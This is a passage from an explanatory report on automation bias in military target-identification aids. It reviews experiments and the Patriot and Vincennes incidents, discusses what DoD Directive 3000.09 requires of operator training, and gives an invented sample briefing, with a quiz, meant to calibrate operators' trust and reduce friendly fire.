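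That strain could also lead to mistaken attacks even when no label is false, because it leaves operators less attention for their orders. Clare's experiment offered little support for this explanation. An experiment with identification software could test it better by recording how much time each operator spent on unnecessary checks before each mistaken attack.

A questionnaire about trust would not be enough to identify the operators at risk. In a 2026 simulator study of army aviators, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory (USAARL) concluded that aviators' stated trust in automation does not by itself predict how they will use it.

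### The kind of error matters

Two operators with equally low trust in a system can also make opposite mistakes. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones using a collision-avoidance aid. The unreliable versions of the aid tended either to miss possible collisions or to give false alarms, and the researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable.

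Trust fell by a similar amount whether the aid tended to miss collisions or give false alarms, but behaviour differed. Participants complied more with the aid's alerts when it tended to miss collisions, and relied more on its silence when it tended to give false alarms. This agrees with the results that Mayer and colleagues reviewed, and with the model that Dixon and Wickens tested in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* on people who searched for targets while flying a simulated drone. Jackson and colleagues also matched how noticeable the errors were, which makes it less likely that false alarms change behaviour only because they attract more attention.

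How too much or too little trust would affect target decisions depends on what the alert tells the operator. Some identification systems mark enemies, while others mark friends. A system that marks friends might use a device on a soldier's rifle that signals a transponder on another soldier's helmet and waits for a reply.

| The system's alert | After many false alarms | After many misses |
|---|---|---|
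| "Hostile" | Operators ignore correct alerts and let enemies go | Operators inspect unmarked vehicles, which takes time |
| "Friendly" | Operators ignore correct warnings and may attack a friend | Operators stop treating silence as a sign of an enemy, and hold fire longer |

The table is a prediction, because nobody in the collision experiment chose a target, but it suggests why a briefing that only calls a system "unreliable" could have opposite effects with two different weapons. Operators might hold fire when they should attack if the system marks enemies, whereas if it marks friends, they might attack someone the system has correctly marked as friendly.

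The table also shows why a missing reply is dangerous in a system that marks friends. An operator who expects every friend to reply will treat a missing reply as proof of an enemy, though the transponder may be broken. Here, overtrust causes a mistaken engagement without the system labeling anyone hostile. Experimenters should therefore ask separately how much operators trust an alert and how much they trust its absence.

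### The Patriot and Vincennes cases

Writers on automation bias often cite two friendly-fire incidents from the 2003 Iraq War. Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* (2015) reports that early in the war, a US Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British fighter jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an enemy missile and fired, killing both crew members. About a week and a half later, a Patriot shot down an American plane and killed its pilot.

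The article says that the soldiers overseeing the almost fully automated system "deferred to the machine's analysis". *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* says only that automation bias was implicated. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses case studies, including Army and Navy air-defence incidents, to examine the roles of users, technical design and organisations.

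These accounts support the conclusion that a machine can misidentify a friendly aircraft and that human supervision may fail to stop the attack. They don't show that the crews expected too much of the Patriot. Showing that would require evidence of what the crews had heard about its errors, what they believed at the time, and whether they had the information and time to reach a different conclusion.

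The system's design makes trust even harder to infer. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by Scientific American, describes an on-screen warning that the system will fire if the operator takes no action. With such a design, an operator who trusts the machine and one who is still deciding both do nothing. If the system had needed approval to fire, the undecided operator's delay would have saved the aircraft.

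The US Navy's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 seems to be the opposite case, one of too little trust. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and acted on their own wrong judgement. Ignoring a machine can therefore also kill people. But a crew can make the same decision by misreading a display under stress, even if they trust it.

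Friendly fire also usually has several causes. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes the failure to identify a target as the last link in a chain that can include faulty equipment, poor communication, navigation errors and lapses in fire discipline. Any of these might have changed the outcome, so an investigator who finds evidence of overtrust still has to ask whether a more sceptical crew would have held fire.

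Investigators study crews that made mistakes, but not crews that trusted the system just as much and correctly shot down a missile. A collection of disasters therefore can't show how often a given level of trust leads to one. If units kept a copy of each briefing and, before every deployment, recorded what operators expected of the system, investigators could compare the crew involved in an incident with crews that had faced similar targets and made no mistake.

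## Preparing a pre-mission briefing

A unit that wants operators to be careful can understate a system's accuracy, tell them its true accuracy, or let them see it fail in training. Each approach has some merit, but understating accuracy has drawbacks that the other two avoid.

### Lowering expectations on purpose

The argument for a pessimistic briefing is that people expect too much of machines. An operator who does so may attack a friendly vehicle because of a false label, whereas expecting too little may only waste time on checks. Low expectations also outlasted high ones in the study by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, so a pessimistic figure might keep operators alert for days. The gamers in the MIT experiment may have searched better after reading complaints.

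But low expectations can also lead to mistaken attacks. In the example of the 400 vehicles, the operator who believed the software was right only 60 percent of the time fired at vehicles it had correctly labelled friendly. The MIT operators who read the complaints also made most of the mistaken attacks, although it is unclear why.

A commander who wants more caution can order operators never to fire on a label alone. This order only raises the amount of evidence they need before an attack, whereas a false accuracy figure also makes them discount the labels that should stop them from firing.

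Operators may also find out that the briefing was false. If they hear that a system is poor and then see it work well for a month, they have reason to dismiss the next warning as another exaggeration, even if it accurately describes a serious fault. An experimenter could test this prediction by giving operators a false figure for one system and then a true figure for another.

A misleading briefing also leaves commanders answerable for the errors it causes. Konaev and colleagues point out that the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI hold people responsible for the outcomes of AI systems. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case of such responsibility that did not involve AI. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers whose radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all seemed to locate the enemy. Ramos authorised them to fire, but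 they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. The reports behind that decision were honest mistakes, and a commander who had knowingly given operators a false figure would be in a much worse position.

### Which accuracy figure to give

A briefing can truthfully describe a system's record in several ways, some much more useful than others. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three of these descriptions in an experiment with 60 students at the University of Michigan. Each student used a joystick to keep a swarm of simulated drones level while looking for a person in photographs from the drones. A detector gave a "Danger" alert when it found someone. Students could see only one display at a time, so looking at the photographs took time away from flying.

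Every student worked with a less accurate detector and a more accurate one, for 50 ten-second trials each. The less accurate detector gave 24 alerts, of which 13 were right, and stayed silent 26 times, of which 24 were right. Students heard one of these summaries:

| What students heard | Less accurate detector | More accurate detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 90% |
| How often an alert is right, and how often silence is right | 54% and 92% | 78% and 97% |
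| How often it detects a threat, and how often it stays silent when there is none | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% |

The middle row gives predictive values, which are the easiest to act on because an operator who has just received an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. The last row measures something different, and the operator can't convert one to the other without knowing how common threats are.

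The researchers measured reliance as the share of silent trials in which students neither looked at the photographs nor reported a threat. They measured compliance as the share of alerts that students reported as threats without looking at the photographs.

| | Overall accuracy | Predictive values | Detection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, less accurate detector | 46.5% | 83.9% | 37.7% |
| Reliance, more accurate detector | 79.7% | 90.8% | 59.8% |
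| Compliance, less accurate detector | 31.7% | 17.9% | 33.1% |
| Compliance, more accurate detector | 58.3% | 47.8% | 54.7% |
| Total score (of 15), less accurate detector | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Total score (of 15), more accurate detector | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

Students who heard the predictive values relied more on the detector's silence than the other groups did (p = 0.009 and p < 0.001). Those who heard the detection rates had the lowest total scores. Compliance, trust and accuracy at finding threats did not differ significantly between the groups. The better scores came from flying, because students who worried less when the detector was silent looked away from flying less often.

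This helps a busy operator, but it doesn't show that the right figure reduces mistaken attacks. The students also didn't have to tell friend from foe.

Du and colleagues treated 92 percent reliance as ideal when silence was right 92 percent of the time. That would make sense only if students could guess which silences were wrong. If all silences look alike, the best policy is to check either always or never, depending on how serious a miss would be. Du and colleagues also thought that students checked too often after alerts. With a weapon, however, operators should check every "hostile" label before firing.

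The difference between the figures grows when threats are rare. In an example from the same paper, an airport scanner detects 95 percent of threats and stays silent for 95 percent of safe bags, and 1 bag in 100 contains a threat. Of 10,000 bags, the 100 with a threat set off 95 alarms and the 9,900 safe bags set off 495, so only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16 percent, are real. This is much easier to see with counts than with percentages, and Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reasoned more accurately with counts.

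It also helps to explain the conditions in which a system fails. Talone (2019), in *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, had people guard the edge of a search area in virtual reality while a robot looked for objects inside it. The robot was right 90 percent of the time in some surroundings and 10 percent in others. People who knew how reliable it was and what affected its reliability relied on it more when it was doing well and less when it was doing badly, compared with people who had little information. Making the consequences of the robot's mistakes more serious had no such effect, so stressing the stakes is no substitute for explaining where the system fails. A difference of 80 percentage points is unusually large, though, and operators may respond less to a smaller one.

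Even a well-chosen figure has limits. In Shaw's study, informed students identified targets only slightly better than uninformed ones. Riflemen who knew an identification aid's bias followed it more closely than those who did not.

### Letting operators see failures

Being told that a system can fail affects operators much less than seeing it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 23 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

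In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent overlooked this fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. Each group had only about ten students, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the other overlooked it. The first group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the other had learned in training, that the aid can miss faults. Operators with weapons need to learn before the mission that their system can fail.

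The training did not help with a different kind of failure. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74 percent of the students followed its diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely for faults the aid missed. An operator who has seen only false "hostile" labels during training may therefore still trust "friendly" labels too much.

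About a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to reject it. Practice therefore has to teach operators to interpret the evidence as well as look at it.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives less reason for optimism about training. It concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, even in experts. Bahner and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this, since most of their students followed the wrong diagnosis whatever their training. But the large drop in overlooked faults suggests that practice with the right kinds of failure can reduce some errors without eliminating them. A second operator is not a complete safeguard either, because the review found that automation bias can also affect teams.

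Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failures affected people more strongly than good performance did. A practice session full of errors might therefore leave operators with too little trust, unless the instructor explains that errors will be much rarer in the mission.

### Tailoring the briefing

The evidence is too weak to support using operators' age, experience or knowledge of AI to choose which of them to warn about overtrust and which to reassure.

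Younger people trust AI more than older people, according to a survey that Konaev and colleagues cite. They note that the difference could come from age or generation. If it is generational, reluctance to use AI will fade as older officers retire, but if it comes from age, senior commanders will continue to trust AI less than the operators they command. In the warehouse study by Mayer and colleagues, the unfavourable description seemed to affect older adults less than younger ones, but the groups were too small to settle this.

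Military experience is no better a guide, because the West Point cadets may have accepted bad advice less often than the young civilians for reasons other than training. People with a moderate background in AI switched to an AI's answer most often, so a short course on AI may not make operators more careful.

Experts may be better at judging each machine separately. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes an experiment by the US Air Force Research Laboratory and others in which 13 experienced fighter pilots supervised four drones at a time from a cockpit simulator. The pilots watched for errors and chose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one drone was unreliable, but this did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others. Shaw's uninformed students, by contrast, had lost trust in all four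 drones when one was bad.

Expertise is only one possible reason for the result. The pilots also had to report unusual behaviour, which required them to work out which drone was at fault. The study had no beginners doing the same task, and 13 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate loss of trust. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that other studies need to replicate the result. Experts would still benefit from knowing which drone is unreliable, because dealing with it increased the pilots' workload.

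Small subgroups are a particularly poor basis for selecting operators or assigning them different briefings. If one of six people in a subgroup makes a mistake, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to 64 percent. Even with two equally large subgroups, detecting a difference in how a briefing affects them takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

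A safer approach is to give everyone the same briefing, ask each person what they expect of the system, and correct any misunderstandings. A 22-year-old gamer who expects too little of the system then gets help with that misunderstanding, instead of a warning meant for the average gamer.

### What US policy requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), already requires operators to understand the limits of their systems. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets on their own, as well as semi-autonomous weapons, in which software may identify possible targets but an operator selects which to attack.

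Under the 2023 text, the armed services must certify that operators are trained in what a system can do, so that they can exercise appropriate judgement and follow the rules of engagement. The services must also review this training periodically and ensure that operators and commanders understand the system's capabilities and limitations under realistic conditions, including possible actions by an adversary. A briefing that deliberately understates a system's accuracy is hard to reconcile with these requirements.

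Before the services field certain autonomous weapons, senior officials must also verify that adequate training is available and in use. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review, so for an aid that only labels targets, the quality of the training depends more on the service. The directive does not specify which accuracy figures operators should be told, how to test their understanding or how many failures they should see during practice.

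These requirements may change. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still quoted the training requirement in March. On June 5, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the department would limit them if it shortened testing or restricted human judgement. The update was due in early September 2026, so anyone preparing a briefing should check the briefing against the latest text.

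### A briefing for day and night

Suppose operators will use an aid that labels vehicles on an evening patrol. It is 94 percent accurate by day and 75 percent accurate by night. A one-page briefing might read as follows (the system and all its figures are invented):

> **Vehicle-labelling aid, version 4**
> **Evening patrol, 18:00 to 20:00**
>
> **What it does.** The aid labels each vehicle on your map "hostile" or "friendly". At about 19:00 it switches to the thermal camera, which does not show painted markings. It makes many more mistakes after that.
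>
> **How often it is wrong.** We tested it on 200 vehicles by day and 200 by night. In each test, 60 vehicles were hostile.
>
> - **Day:** Of 60 vehicles labelled "hostile", 6 were friendly. Of 140 labelled "friendly", 6 were hostile.
> - **Night:** Of 80 vehicles labelled "hostile", 35 were friendly. Of 120 labelled "friendly", 15 were hostile.
>
> If hostile vehicles are rarer tonight than in the tests, a larger share of the "hostile" labels will be wrong.
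>
> **Your job.** Identify every vehicle yourself before you attack it. Never fire on a label alone. If the label is "friendly" but the vehicle looks hostile to you, hold fire and call the commander.
>
> **When you may not fire.** Do not attack anything before 18:30, or from 19:15 to 19:30, when a friendly convoy will cross the area. The aid will still show "hostile" labels at these times. New orders in the chat window replace these orders.

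The briefing leaves out the aid's overall accuracy because operators could mistake it for the chance that a "hostile" label is right, as in the example of the 400 vehicles. It includes the warning about rarer enemies because a "hostile" label is more likely to be wrong when fewer vehicles are hostile. If only 20 of 200 vehicles at night were hostile, the aid would correctly label 15 of them "hostile" but give the same label to 45 friendly vehicles, so three-quarters of its "hostile" labels would be wrong.

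The instruction to hold fire when the label is "friendly" will let some enemies escape. The commander should decide how many escapes to accept, and writing the instruction down makes that decision visible.

### Checking that operators understood

Du and colleagues had their students calculate the accuracy figures for an example with new numbers, and explained again until they got it right. A unit could do the same, then ask a few questions about the mission itself:

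| Question | Correct answer | Likely reason for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At night, the aid labels 20 vehicles "hostile". About how many are hostile? | 11 | "18" uses the day figures, and "15" uses the overall accuracy at night |
| At 19:20, a vehicle has a "hostile" label and looks hostile to you. May you fire? | No | The operator has forgotten the convoy or takes the label as permission |
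| At 19:40, a vehicle looks hostile to you but has a "friendly" label. What do you do? | Hold fire and call the commander | The operator trusts the aid too little, or their own eyes too much |

Operators can give the right answer without believing it, so the instructor should also ask them how many of the next 20 "hostile" labels they personally expect to be correct.

Operators should then practice with both correct and false "hostile" and "friendly" labels, by day and by night. The practice should also include a real enemy appearing during a firing ban. Waiting for errors to occur by chance would take too long. By day, only 6 of 140 "friendly" labels are wrong, so an operator would need to see about 69 of them to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error.

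The instructor should therefore plant the errors, tell the operator that they will be less common on patrol, and point out any that the operator misses. Bahner and colleagues gave similar feedback after each training unit to make sure students noticed the failures. A final practice run with realistic error rates would let operators experience how the aid normally performs.

During the patrol, a line on the screen could show the current figures and whether the orders allow firing. At 19:00, it would change from "6 of 60 'hostile' labels wrong" to "35 of 80 'hostile' labels wrong". Du and colleagues also kept their figures on the screen throughout, but for every group, so their experiment can't show how much the reminder helped. The line should update without a pop-up that could cover new orders.

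Trust ratings are a poor test of whether the briefing worked, since Du and colleagues found no difference in trust between students who behaved quite differently. A better sign is that operators use the aid differently after dark, for example by taking longer over "hostile" labels. A unit could test this in a simulator by giving half its operators the new briefing and half the old one, then comparing their decisions on the same vehicles.

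The review after the patrol should cover errors from trusting the aid too little as well as too much. If it lists only attacks on friendly vehicles, operators could conclude that ignoring the aid is safest. The instructor should also show them the correct labels they rejected, the enemies they let go and the time they spent on checks. Attacks that broke a firing ban belong in a separate list, because better knowledge of the aid would not have prevented them.

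The review can also show whether the briefing is out of date. If the night figures still hold, about 15 to 29 of every 50 "hostile" labels will usually be wrong. A count outside that range probably means that the aid, the surroundings or the share of hostile vehicles has changed. To get a fair count, the unit has to find out what some of the vehicles that nobody attacked really were, because investigators tend to concentrate on the ones that operators destroyed.
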